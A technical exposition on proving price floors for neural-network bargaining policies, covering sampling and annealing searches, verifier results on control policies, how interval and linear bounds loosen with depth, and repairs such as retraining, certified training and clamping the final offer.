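Suppose a seller divides the box for policy B into a five-by-five grid and runs the policy at the centre of each square. The 25 offers range from 53, at x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.1, to 69. The true range is 50 to 70, so a seller who treated 53 as the lowest possible offer would wrongly conclude that the policy was safe.

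A cleverer search has the same limitation. *A Simple Algorithm for Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Rojas, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated annealing, which explores the inputs with random steps. A step that would leave the box bounces back inside. The search always accepts a step that lowers the output, and accepts one that raises it by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T). The temperature T falls over time, so upward steps become rarer. The search keeps the lowest output it has seen.

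The upward steps can move a search out of places where gradient descent would get stuck. In policy B, a search that starts on the flat part can wander across it, climb over the ridge where x1 = x2, and come down towards the breach. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works with any architecture and with policies that the seller can run but not inspect.

Rojas and colleagues define the task as finding an interval that contains every output, but their algorithm returns the lowest output among the inputs it has visited. They prove that this number converges to the true minimum as the number of steps grows without limit. They give no rate for a finite number of steps, because the rate depends on features of the network's surface that an outside observer cannot measure. When the search stops, the seller cannot tell how much lower the offers can go.

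Their tests do not settle this either. They trained networks to imitate functions with known minima and compared the results with those minima, not with the networks' own lowest outputs. One network differed from its function by about 1 on average, so its true minimum may not be close to the function's.

SobolBox, an entry in the 2025 verification contest, treats such a search as a proof. It spreads sample inputs evenly over the region, improves the best ones by local search, and reports the claim as proved if the resulting range stays within the limit. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 SobolBox answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with 5 for the next worst verifier. With the tolerance of one millionth, the count rose to 437, because more of the other verifiers' counterexamples then contradicted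 its claimed proofs.

### Undecided results on real control policies

Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, studied undecided results on networks of about the size a bargaining agent might use. They analysed three kinds of control policy:

- Pensieve is the video-streaming network described earlier. They trained one version with layers of 128 neurons (103,174 parameters) and one with layers of 64 (27,142 parameters).
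- CMARS assigns radio capacity to groups of mobile users. It has 19 inputs, two or three layers of 32 neurons, and 15 or 30 possible allocations.
- Aurora adjusts how fast a computer sends data. It has nine inputs, three layers of 128 neurons and one continuous output.

The properties compare two runs of the same policy on slightly different inputs. Some require that changing the inputs by at most 0.01 never causes a large change in the decision. Others require the decision to move in a sensible direction. For example, Pensieve should not cut the video quality by three or more levels when the connection gets faster.

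Zangooei and colleagues split these properties into smaller queries and gave them to Marabou, α,β-CROWN and Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver, with a ten-minute limit per query. Each answer was "safe", "unsafe" with a counterexample, or "unknown". They also varied the coverage, the share of each input's range that the query includes. At 60% coverage, for example, a query leaves out the lowest and highest fifths of every range.

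Marabou could not handle Pensieve's architecture, so only the other two tools ran on it. They decided most queries at 60% and 80% coverage but left a substantially larger share undecided at 100%, especially for the property about small input changes. The smaller network performed almost as well as the larger one during training, and the tools left about 45% fewer queries undecided on it. For about 60% of the decided queries on the larger network, only one of the two tools finished in time. Some queries that were safe at one stage of training became unsafe later.

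Gurobi decided every query on the two-layer versions of CMARS but ran out of time on some for the three-layer versions. With 15 allocations, the three-layer policy had many more violations and more undecided queries than the two-layer one, and Marabou found up to 30% more of its violations than Gurobi did. With 30 allocations, both policies mostly satisfied the properties, and α,β-CROWN decided every query on the three-layer one. In one extreme violation, a change of 0.001 in the inputs to a two-layer policy with 30 allocations raised the allocation from 3 units to 29.

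Aurora is the closest to a policy that outputs a price. The results were the same for all three of its properties:

| Coverage of each input | Marabou | Gurobi | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | safe | safe | safe |
| 100% | undecided | unsafe | undecided |

Using only Marabou and α,β-CROWN would have left three results undecided, all of them real violations. The proofs at 70% coverage apply to only about 4% of the full box's volume, because they cover the middle 70% of each of the nine input ranges.

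Policy B would look safe under the same treatment. Its lowest offer is 56 at 60% coverage and 53 at 80%, and it falls below 52 only when coverage exceeds about 87%. Partial coverage is a particular problem in bargaining because the deadline is at the edge of the box, and any talks that run to the end reach that edge.

The study probably overstates how many queries a seller would have to leave undecided. Its properties need two copies of the network, but an offer floor needs only one. A seller with one policy to check can also wait longer than ten minutes. The study describes only a computer with an ordinary processor, but α,β-CROWN is built to use graphics processors.

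### Counterexamples that seem unrealistic

A counterexample may be an input that the seller never expects to see. Zangooei and colleagues suggest narrowing the property's input limits when a counterexample is uncommon or shows behaviour that the designer wants. This is riskier for a seller, because the buyer chooses the bids and can wait for the deadline, and so can steer the talks into a state that the seller excluded as rare. The seller can safely exclude a state only if the software makes it impossible.

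Suppose that bids run from 30 to 80, and that the seller's software accepts any bid at least as high as the offer it would otherwise make. In policy B, all the offers below 52 occur when x1 is above 0.8, which means the bid is above 70, so the software would accept the bid instead of sending the low offer. If the seller adds to the query the condition that the bid is below the offer, the remaining offers are all above 55. The original claim about the network is still false, but the narrower claim about the offers the software sends is true.

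### The cost of each mistake

If time runs out with 52 still inside the bracket, the seller could wrongly treat the alarm as a breach or wrongly dismiss it. Treating it as a breach would mean withdrawing policy A, which never offers below 60, with no counterexample to retrain it on. Dismissing the alarm in policy B would leave in place a price that any buyer who found it could use repeatedly.

The available results do not support treating every failed proof as a false alarm, or every one as a real breach. In the experiment by Salman and colleagues on handwritten digits, about half of the cases that the tightest triangle bound failed to prove were safe. In the Aurora experiment, none of the undecided properties held.

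In the verification contest, a wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a correct one gains, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more than 93.75% likely to be right. A seller can do a similar calculation because even a low floor limits the possible loss. Policy B's floor of 45 means that no accepted offer can lose more than 7, although the true maximum loss is 2.

Suppose the seller expects to sell 1,000 items and would lose 1,000 in profit by withdrawing a safe policy. Keeping an unsafe one could cost up to 7,000 if every buyer found the breach. The seller should then keep the policy only if the chance of a breach is below one in eight. It can't reliably estimate that chance, because a search that finds no breach lowers it by an unknown amount. For a policy with few inputs, it is therefore usually better to do more computing, and four boxes were enough to settle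 both examples here. If the result is still undecided, the seller can truthfully state the floor it has proved, such as 45, but not 52.

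## How bounds loosen as the network gets deeper

Policies A and B have one hidden layer, meaning one layer of ReLUs between the inputs and the price. Trained policies often have two or three, and bounds tend to loosen with each added layer.

A layer with matrix [[1, 1], [1, −1]] receives two numbers, a and b, and outputs a + b and a − b. Two such layers in a row output 2a and 2b, because (a + b) + (a − b) = 2a and (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b. If a and b each lie between −1 and 1, their intervals have half-width 1. Each pair of layers doubles the half-width, so after an even number of layers L, the true half-width is 2^(L/2). Interval propagation gives 2^L, because it treats each layer's two inputs as independent and adds their half-widths.

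| Layers | True half-width | Interval half-width | Overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 times |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 times |
| 6 | 8 | 64 | 8 times |
| 10 | 32 | 1,024 | 32 times |

Suppose a final weighted sum turns the output of ten layers into offers from 60 to 65. The true range is 5 wide, but the computed interval would be 160 wide, from −17.5 to 142.5.

Linear relaxation is exact on this stack because the opposite terms in a and b cancel. It loses accuracy only at unstable neurons, so it would stay exact with a ReLU after every layer if the biases kept every neuron on. Interval propagation can lose accuracy at every layer, even in a network with no ReLUs.

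### Interval bounds before training

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure this loss with a ratio:

tightness = true half-width / interval half-width

A tightness of 1 means the interval is exact. The ten-layer stack has a tightness of 1/32, or about 0.03. Policy A has a tightness of 0.25 over its whole box, because its true range is 10 wide and its interval is 40 wide.

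For two layers of weighted sums, they prove that the intervals are exact for every box only if all paths between the same input and output have the same sign, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it. Policy A breaks this condition. When both neurons are on, the paths from the bid to the offer have weights 20 and −20, and the paths from the time left have weights −10 and 20. The true effects are the sums, 0 and 10, but interval propagation adds the absolute values and gets 40 and 30. For a square box in this part of the input region, the tightness is 10/70 = 1/7.

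Networks usually start training with random weights, so the paths have random signs. With d neurons in the hidden layer, there are d paths from each input to each output. The sum of d numbers with random signs grows roughly as the square root of d, while the sum of their sizes grows as d. The tightness therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√d. For weights drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, the exact formula is

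tightness(d) = √π × Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d × Γ(d/2))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The tightness is 0.79 for a width of 2, 0.39 for 10, 0.125 for 100 and 0.056 for 500.

Depth does more damage than width. Mao and colleagues prove that a network with L layers of weights has a tightness of at most

tightness(d) to the power ⌊L/2⌋

where d is the width of the narrowest hidden layer and ⌊L/2⌋ is half of L, rounded down. A network always has one more layer of weights than it has hidden layers. For hidden layers of 100 neurons, the formula gives:

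| Hidden layers | Layers of weights | Tightness at most | Interval too wide by at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.125 | 8 times |
| 3 | 4 | 0.016 | 64 times |
| 5 | 6 | 0.002 | 512 times |
| 9 | 10 | 0.00003 | 32,700 times |

The real loss is usually larger, because the proof counts layers in pairs. The argument about random signs applies at every hidden layer, so a rough estimate for wide layers is a factor of 8 per hidden layer, or 64 for two hidden layers and 512 for three.

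These results assume a deep linear network, which has no ReLUs, and independent random weights before any training. They also compare average widths, so the bounds for a particular network may be tighter or looser. Smaller initial weights do not reduce the relative looseness, because they shrink the true range and the interval by the same factor.

ReLUs make the loss of tightness slightly smaller. At any input, about half the neurons in a random layer are off, so fewer paths cancel. For one wide hidden layer, Mao and colleagues prove that ReLUs multiply the tightness by about √2, and a simulation gave a factor of 1.417. They also measured tightness in a standard seven-layer image network and variants of it before training. It fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, as in the linear networks.

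For ReLU networks, local tightness is the tightness of the bounds in a region so small that no neuron switches on or off. On a small image network, this local figure differed from the exact one by at most 0.5% when each pixel could change by up to 0.05, and by 2.2% at 0.1. A seller's box covers the whole range of every input, and many neurons may switch inside it. The local figure is therefore a better guide to the small boxes a verifier creates by splitting that box than to the whole box.

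### Interval bounds after training

The training method can change the tightness of the bounds by a factor of several hundred. Adversarial training searches for the inputs that cause the worst errors and trains the network on them. Interval training trains the network to perform well even at the worst output that its interval bounds allow. Mao and colleagues compared five methods on a four-layer network that classifies small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Each pixel value could change by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. The last column gives the share of images for which a verifier proved that no such change could cause a wrong answer.

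| Training method | Tightness | Accuracy | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given |
| COLT, no interval bounds | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R, interval bounds as a mild penalty | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR, interval bounds on small sub-boxes | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| Interval (IBP) | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |

Adversarial training left the intervals about 1,000 times too wide. Interval training made them nearly exact, but accuracy was 18 percentage points lower. When the images could change by up to 8 instead of 2, adversarial training had a tightness of 0.007 and an accuracy of 69.3%, while interval training had a tightness of 0.977 and an accuracy of 42.2%.

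IBP-R had the most proofs but a tightness of only 0.033, so a strong verifier can prove a lot about a network even when its interval bounds are loose. The comparison is a little uneven because the accuracy and proof figures for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

Interval training can also reverse the usual effect of depth. When Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers this way, the tightness fell quickly up to seven layers and then rose. The share of training images that interval bounds could certify peaked at seven layers. They attribute this to the deepest networks having to give up accuracy to keep their intervals narrow. Making the seven-layer network up to 16 times as wide kept raising the certified share, though by less each time.

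The networks they tested that most resemble a bargaining policy had six fully connected layers and classified handwritten digits. After interval training, the network with 100 neurons per layer had a tightness of 0.871. For a linear network of that size with random weights, the bound above is about 0.002. With 400 neurons per layer, tightness was slightly lower, at 0.803, but accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.3% and the proved share from 67.7% to 79.9%.

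### How linear bounds lose accuracy with depth

Salman and colleagues point out that in linear relaxation, loose bounds in early layers make the bounds in later layers even looser. A neuron that is always on can then look unstable, and the verifier replaces its exact formula with a triangle relaxation.

Policy C shows the effect. It adds a second hidden layer to policy A without changing any offer. With h1 and h2 as before,

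s = h1 − 2 h2

h3 = ReLU(s + 0.5)

h4 = ReLU(s + 0.25)

offer = 50 + 30 h3 − 20 h4

Since h1 is always at least 2 h2, s is never negative and both new neurons are always on. The offer is therefore 50 + 30(s + 0.5) − 20(s + 0.25) = 60 + 10s, which is policy A's offer.

The backward pass gives policy A bounds of 50 and 80, which correspond to s between −1 and 2. The sum entering h3 then appears to run from −0.5 to 2.5, and the sum entering h4 from −0.75 to 2.25. Both neurons look unstable, so the verifier uses the lines h3 ≥ s + 0.5 and h4 ≤ 0.75(s + 1), which give

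offer ≥ 50 + 30(s + 0.5) − 15(s + 1) = 50 + 15s.

With s as low as −1, the floor is 35. Choosing the best slope for h3, which is one half, raises it to 42.5.

| Method | Floor for policy A | Floor for policy C |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 40 | 5 |
| Backward pass, standard slopes | 50 | 35 |
| Backward pass, best slope for h3 | 50 | 42.5 |
| True lowest offer | 60 | 60 |

Splitting also takes more work. One split on the sign of x1 − x2 gives policy A a floor of 60. In policy C, the same split shows that s is at least 0 in both halves. But if the verifier keeps the old intervals for h3 and h4, as many do to save time, the floor is only 50. It then has to split h4 in each half, which makes four parts instead of two. If it updates the intervals after the first split, they show that h3 and h4 are always on, and the floor is 60 without another split.

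Carrying a linear bound all the way back to the inputs can give a looser bound than stopping partway. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) proves that the difference can be arbitrarily large. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron's input z ranges from −1 to 2, and ten layers after it each double its output h. The standard linear lower bound is h ≥ z, which allows h to be −1, so the bound on the final output is −1,024. Interval propagation gives 0, the true minimum, because a ReLU output is never negative. Both bounds are sound, so a verifier can compute both and keep the higher one.

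### Measured gaps

Chiu and Zhang (2023), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, measured the gaps on networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons that read handwritten digits. For 1,000 images that the network classified correctly, they counted how many each method could prove safe against changes of a given total size. An attack that searched for wrong answers gave an upper limit on the number of safe images. These are the results for the adversarially trained network:

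| Method | Size 1.0 | Size 1.3 | Size 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit from the attack | 774 | 614 | 471 |
| Semidefinite method with tight hidden bounds | 762 | 569 | 411 |
| α,β-CROWN, up to 300 seconds | 672 | 399 | 248 |
| Tightest triangle bound | 209 | 25 | 11 |
| CROWN | 45 | 7 | 1 |

With only two hidden layers, the tightest triangle bound proved at most about a quarter of the possibly safe images to be safe, and almost none in the larger regions. The semidefinite method came close to the limit at the smallest region size but fell 60 images short at the largest. It took 38 to 56 seconds per image, compared with 8 to 11 for the triangle bound.

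Chiu and Zhang also tested networks with four, six and nine hidden layers, and the gap generally grew with depth. Other comparisons are less clear because the networks differ in more than depth. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found that the linear program with triangles verified a larger share of images on the nine-layer network than on the six-layer one, but the nine-layer network was also twice as wide.

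A full semidefinite relaxation uses a square matrix with one row for each input and each neuron, plus one extra row. For a digit classifier with 200 neurons, Chiu and Zhang give 986 rows, which is near the limit of standard solvers. A bargaining policy with two inputs and 200 neurons needs only 203 rows.

### Functions that relaxations cannot bound exactly

A seller could try to avoid loose bounds by finding another network that makes the same offers but is easier to bound. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examines when this is possible. In the paper, a network is precise for a relaxation if the relaxation gives the network's exact lowest and highest outputs on every box of inputs.

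If the policy has one input, such as the time left, any piecewise linear function that only rises or only falls can be computed by a network for which even interval propagation gives exact bounds. With a suitable network, the triangle relaxation is also exact for convex piecewise linear functions, whose slope never decreases. Multi-neuron relaxations can be exact for every piecewise linear function, using a single hidden layer.

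With two inputs, even the larger of two numbers, max(x, y), has no precise network for the triangle relaxation or any weaker single-neuron method. The proof has four steps:

1. A finite network divides the plane into finitely many pieces. Somewhere on the line x = y there is therefore a small square in which neurons switch on or off only along that line.
2. Within this square, a network with one ReLU, of the form b + w1x + w2y + α ReLU(x − y), can replace the whole network, however deep, and its triangle bounds are at least as tight.
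3. The only network of this form that computes the maximum is y + ReLU(x − y).
4. On the box where x and y run from 0 to 1, the triangle gives this network an upper bound of 1.5, although the maximum is 1.

The same is true of the lower of two numbers, because min(x, y) = −max(−x, −y). Suppose a seller computes two prices, p and q, each between 60 and 70, and offers the lower one, p − ReLU(p − q). The lowest possible offer is 60, but the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of 55. The theorem concerns exact bounds on every box, though, and a seller needs only one lower bound on one box. If the reservation value is 52, a bound of 55 is enough.

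Multi-neuron relaxations can bound the maximum exactly, but they can still give loose bounds on other networks. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives an example for the tightest relaxation that treats each layer separately, with all the neurons in the layer taken together. The first layer has two ReLUs and can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not (1, 1), the point halfway between them. Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains (1, 1), so the relaxation must include it. The later layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, where u1 and u2 are the outputs of the first layer. This is 0 at (1, 1) but at least 1 at every point the first layer can reach. If the offer were 45 plus 10 times this number, the lowest possible offer would be 55, but the relaxation could not prove a bound above 45.

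Scaling up the weights can make the error large in absolute terms, but Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that the relative error is also unbounded. For any number T, there is a network whose relaxed range is at least T times as wide as its true range. One of their constructions has a single input x between −1 and 1. Its first layer outputs u1 = ReLU(x) and u2 = ReLU(1 − x). The product u1(u1 + u2 − 1) is zero for every x, but positive at some points that the relaxation allows. The later layers approximate a large multiple of this product, so the true output stays close to zero while the upper bound can be arbitrarily high.

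Relaxing several layers together removes the limit only if the relaxation covers the whole network. Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that the limit remains when the relaxation covers any fixed share of the layers below 100%, even 99%. They add layers that pass their inputs through unchanged, until no group of layers relaxed together reaches from the beginning of the network to the end. Like policy C's second layer, these layers don't change the network's outputs, but they can loosen the bounds.

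The best layer-by-layer relaxation becomes exact once the verifier splits the input region into parts whose images stay convex at every layer. A tighter relaxation can need far fewer parts. For a network that computes the maximum of d numbers, Mao, Zhang and Vechev show that splitting neurons with a single-neuron relaxation needs 2^(d−1) parts to get exact bounds (512 for the highest of ten prices), while the multi-neuron relaxation needs one.

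### Policies with two or three hidden layers

Interval propagation alone is unlikely to prove a floor for a policy of this depth over its full input box. Suppose a policy has two hidden layers of 100 neurons and its offers run from 60 to 70. If its intervals are 64 times too wide, which is the rough estimate for random weights, their half-width is 320. To prove a floor of 52, the seller needs a half-width of at most 8 in each small box, so it has to cut each input range into about 40 pieces. That takes 1,600 boxes for two inputs, which a computer can check almost instantly, but about 164 billion for seven. With three hidden layers and a factor of 512, two inputs need about 102,000 boxes, which is still manageable. An adversarially trained policy could need many more.

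Linear relaxation gives better lower bounds on the offer, and the quality of the hidden-layer bounds matters more as layers are added. *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (2023) compares three kinds of hidden-layer bounds: naive, weak and strong, in increasing order of computation. The weak bounds, which come from linear programs, gave the best results overall. Naive bounds worked just as well on shallower networks, and strong bounds did better than weak ones on deeper networks. The paper suggests using naive bounds for the first layers, weak ones in the middle and strong ones for the deepest. If the seller's network has two or three hidden layers and there is only one input box to check, computing strong bounds for every layer is usually practical.

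Evidence from complete verifiers is mixed. They left more queries undecided on the three-layer radio-capacity policy with 15 allocations than on the two-layer one, but the best of them solved every contest problem on the six-layer aircraft networks. So if a policy with few inputs and two or three hidden layers gets a poor first bound, it is worth splitting the input box further before concluding that the floor cannot be proved.

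## Changing the policy so that its floor can be proved

After a failed proof, a seller may need to change its policy either because the policy is unsafe or because the bound is too loose. Policy B offers 50 in one corner of the box, so no method can prove a floor of 52 for it. Policy A never offers below 52, but the fastest linear bound proves a floor of only 50. In rough order of effort, the seller can train a smaller network, use simpler activation functions, retrain on counterexamples, or train against a certified bound. The seller can also leave the network unchanged and clamp the final price, which takes one line of code and raises the question of whether the network needs to be analysed at all.

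### Smaller networks and simpler activations

A network with fewer neurons is usually easier to verify. Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, train networks to run auctions, using only two hidden layers of 20 neurons so that an integer program can check each network. They also tried a rival method with layers of 50 neurons, and checking one of those networks took 21 to 100 minutes with five bidders.

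A seller who already has a large policy can train a small network to copy its offers, which is called distillation. Only the copy then needs a proof, though its prices may differ slightly from the original's.

A seller whose network ends in a single sigmoid can drop it and move the threshold to match. This doesn't work for an offer with three issues, because the package's utility adds up three sigmoids. The designer can instead replace each sigmoid with a function made of three straight pieces, which a verifier can handle exactly. One such function is ReLU(0.2z + 0.5) − ReLU(0.2z − 0.5), which rises from 0 to 1 as z goes from −2.5 to 2.5.

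Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, made changes like these to RegretNet, a neural network that runs auctions. RegretNet takes the bids and outputs each bidder's chance of winning each item and each bidder's payment. Its designers wanted bidders to gain nothing by lying about what the items are worth to them, so training searches for profitable lies by gradient ascent and penalises the network for them. This search can miss the most profitable lie.

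Curry and colleagues replaced RegretNet's softmax with sparsemax, which turns a list of scores into the nearest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Scores of 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.7 and 0.3, while scores of 1.5 and 0.2 become 1 and 0. They also replaced the sigmoid with a piecewise linear function. With these changes, an integer program could find a bidder's most profitable lie exactly, given everyone's true values.

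To speed up the program, they added a penalty to the training loss that discourages unstable neurons. If a neuron's sum lies between l and u, the penalty is −tanh(1 + lu). Policy A's first neuron, with limits −1 and 2, would add 0.76 to the loss. A neuron with limits 1 and 2 is always on and would subtract almost 1.

RegretNet also has a built-in rule that no bidder pays more than its winnings are worth to it, which amounts to respecting the bidder's reservation value. The rule multiplies two of the network's outputs, and products are hard for integer programs. In one version, Curry and colleagues removed the rule, penalised overpayment during training, and clipped the payments afterwards. These are the averages for one bidder and two items, each worth between 0 and 1 to the bidder:

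| Network | Seconds per check | Revenue | Gain from lying: gradient search | Gain from lying: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in payment rule | 25.6 | 0.593 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| Built-in rule, stability penalty | 7.2 | 0.569 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Learned rule, stability penalty | 0.034 | 0.568 | 0.009 | 0.011 |

The gradient search found only about 70% to 84% of the true gain from lying. The best auction with no gain from lying earns 0.55, and the networks earn more only because they allow some. Removing the built-in rule made checking about 200 times faster, but it saved much less time with two bidders. Without the rule, 5.5% of the test points had payments above the bidder's value before clipping, by at most 0.0053. Clipping reduced revenue by about 1%.

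Curry and colleagues ran 1,000 checks, each covering one set of true values, so the results don't bound the gain at other values.

### Retraining on counterexamples

At policy B's counterexample, h1 is 2, h2 is 1 and the offer is 50. Suppose the seller penalises the shortfall of 2 at that input and adjusts only the last layer. A gradient step of size 1/3 raises the constant by 1/3, the weight on h1 by 2/3 and the weight on h2 by 1/3:

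offer = 60.33 + 10.67 h1 − 29.67 h2

The offer at the counterexample is now exactly 52, and no other input gives a lower offer. Other offers rise by 0.33 to 2.

In a larger network, raising the offer at one input can lower it at another, so the seller has to run the verifier again after each round. It also isn't obvious which inputs to train on, or how many, as Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) note in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*.

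Guo and colleagues tested this kind of retraining on auctions for a single item. In 1981, Roger Myerson derived the auction that earns the seller the most when bidders' values are independent. Bidders have no reason to lie only if a winner who raises its bid still wins, and Myerson's rule can break this condition when values are correlated. Guo and colleagues train a small network to imitate a version of the rule, then use integer programs to search for a winning bid that would lose if raised. If they find one, they add a penalty for that case and continue training.

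Usually they didn't need to. With two bidders, the first network they trained passed the check on all but two of the distributions they tried. With three to five bidders, at least 6 of every 10 training runs passed, so when a run failed they could train again from a new random start. With two bidders, revenue was on average 0.26% below an upper limit that no such auction can reach, compared with 2.7% for a RegretNet checked in the same way. On bids from eBay, an Ethereum market and an electricity market, the gap was 2.0%, compared with 22% for an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid or a well-chosen minimum price, whichever is higher.

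The exceptions were two distributions that they designed to be difficult. They trained 100 networks on each, and gave those that failed the check 10,000 more steps with counterexamples. If a network still failed, they raised the winner's price during the auction to a level above which the winner could never lose.

On one of these distributions, the best network that passed from the start earned 0.4517. The best one that passed only after retraining earned 0.4516, so retraining alone gained nothing. The best network that never passed earned 0.4632 with its prices corrected, close to the upper limit of 0.4678. On the other distribution, the corresponding figures were 0.4347, 0.4410 and 0.4441, but the last two are within sampling error of each other. Some networks that had passed failed after further ordinary training.

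Retraining can also change behaviour that was fine. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), repeated rounds of verification and fine-tuning produced controllers that were proved safe, but the paper's own method, which adds a small patch to the controller, was faster and changed the behaviour less. Another kind of patch changed the behaviour even less, but the verifier could not handle the resulting network architecture.

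### Training against a certified bound

The seller can penalise the certified floor rather than single inputs, for example by adding λ × ReLU(52 − floor) to the training loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The backward pass computes the floor from the weights by ordinary arithmetic, so gradient descent can raise it.

The result depends on how tight the bound is. Suppose training changes only the weight on h2 in policy B, and call that weight −w. For w up to 40, the backward pass with the best slopes gives a floor of 60 − w/2, while interval propagation gives 60 − w.

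| Training stops when | Weight on h2 | Offer at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No repair (policy B) | −30 | 50 |
| The true lowest offer is 52 | −28 | 52 |
| The linear floor is 52 | −16 | 64 |
| The interval floor is 52 | −8 | 72 |

With a weight of −16, one backward pass over the whole box proves the claim, but the policy no longer gives a discount to a buyer who bids high at the deadline. With a weight of −8, the seller asks that buyer for 72, which could lose the deal. Interval training also made image classifiers much less accurate. A seller who can split the box can use tighter bounds and change the policy less.

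Chaudhury and colleagues trained controllers for simulated vehicles with CROWN bounds in the loss. One term penalised the volume of the region the vehicle could occupy according to the bounds. Raising the weight on this term from 0.05 to 4 made the bounds much tighter, while the vehicles behaved almost identically. One of their networks had three hidden layers of 16, 32 and 16 neurons, about the size of a small bargaining policy. They warn that a penalty does not guarantee that the trained controller meets its specification, so the controller still needs a final check.

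*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to agents that learn from rewards. The method encloses all the actions a policy could take if its observations were slightly wrong, and penalises the width of that enclosure. Verifiers could then handle input errors up to nine times as large as with standard training. Policy A's offers are meant to vary by 10, however, so applying this penalty to the whole input box would push the policy towards charging every buyer the same price. Penalising only the shortfall below 52 avoids this.

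A proof normally applies to one fixed set of weights, but *SafeAdapt* (2026) certifies a region of weights and lets later training move only within it. Policy A, for example, stays at or above 52 for any weight on h2 between −28 and 0. A seller who proves this could keep adjusting that weight within that range without a new proof.

### Building the floor into the last layer

The last repair replaces the network's offer y with

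52 + ReLU(y − 52),

which equals y when y is above 52 and 52 otherwise. A ReLU output is never negative, so one interval pass proves a floor of 52. It does not matter how deep the network is or how loose the bounds on y are. For policy B, interval propagation puts y between 30 and 80, so y − 52 lies between −22 and 28, the ReLU's output between 0 and 28, and the final offer between 52 and 80. The proof also survives rounding, because adding a non-negative number to 52 cannot give a result below 52.

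The clamp doesn't change any of policy A's offers, since they are all at least 60. In policy B it raises the offers in the thin triangle where they fall below 52 and doesn't change offers in the other 99% of the box. The seller must apply the clamp after any rounding of prices, because rounding afterward could push an offer back below the floor.

A tighter method can fail to prove the floor. The backward pass bounds policy A's y between 50 and 80, so the new neuron's sum lies between −2 and 28. Under the standard rule, the neuron's lower line then has slope 1, which gives 52 + (y − 52) = y and a floor of only 50. To prove a floor of 52, the seller needs to use slope 0 for that neuron or use the interval pass.

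### Whether the clamp makes the analysis unnecessary

The clamp is a strong argument against range analysis. It needs no verifier, splitting or retraining. It works for networks far too large to verify, and its guarantee still holds if the seller retrains the policy. It also covers inputs outside the box, such as the negative time that made policy A offer 51. It doesn't exclude any safe policy, because it leaves a policy that never offers below 52 unchanged.

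A clamp certifies only the number written into it. A seller whose reservation value rises can simply change that number, but without range analysis, the seller doesn't know whether the new clamp will change the policy's offers. For policy A, the certified floor of 59.5 shows that no clamp up to 59.5 would change them.

The clamp can also hide a badly trained policy. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) use the term "action aliasing" for cases where a safeguard that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one maps many unsafe actions to the same safe action. An offer of 52 from a clamped policy could come from a network output of 51 or of 20. With the clamp, policy B still offers its lowest price to the buyer who bids the most at the deadline, but the seller now breaks even on that sale instead of losing money.

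The clamp can also reveal the seller's limit to the buyer. With no time left, clamped policy B lowers its price from 60 to 52 as the bid rises from 0 to 0.8, and stays at 52 for higher bids. A buyer who tries several high bids can guess that 52 is the limit. The seller could hide its limit by setting the clamp at 54, but it would then never offer a price between 52 and 54. If analysis proves that the unclamped network never goes below 52, as it does for policy A, the clamp never takes effect and so reveals nothing. The seller could also record the unclamped outputs, but the record would cover only states reached in past talks.

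Aliasing also makes training harder. Where the clamp is active, small changes in the weights don't change the offer, so the gradient is zero. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more harm when the safeguard was part of the policy than when the learning algorithm treated it as part of the environment. Penalizing the gap between the original and corrected actions largely offset the harm. Curry and colleagues avoided the problem by clipping payments only after training.

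Packages with several issues need more than a clamp on each number. Suppose an agent has utility o1 + 2 o2 + 3 o3 and a reserve of 2.5, and its network proposes shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, worth 2.0. The nearest acceptable package adds 0.5/14 times the weights 1, 2 and 3, which gives about 0.24, 0.37 and 0.51. Near the edges this correction can push a share above 1, so the layer has to handle several constraints together. *CAffNet* (2026) does this with an explicit formula for any number of linear constraints, and *Pinet* (2025) does it for convex sets, which contain every point between any two of their members. These methods make it easier to correct offers on several issues, but the difficulty remains when the agent needs a good result on either of two issues, because its acceptable packages do not form a convex set, and when the discounted reserve is so high that no package meets it.

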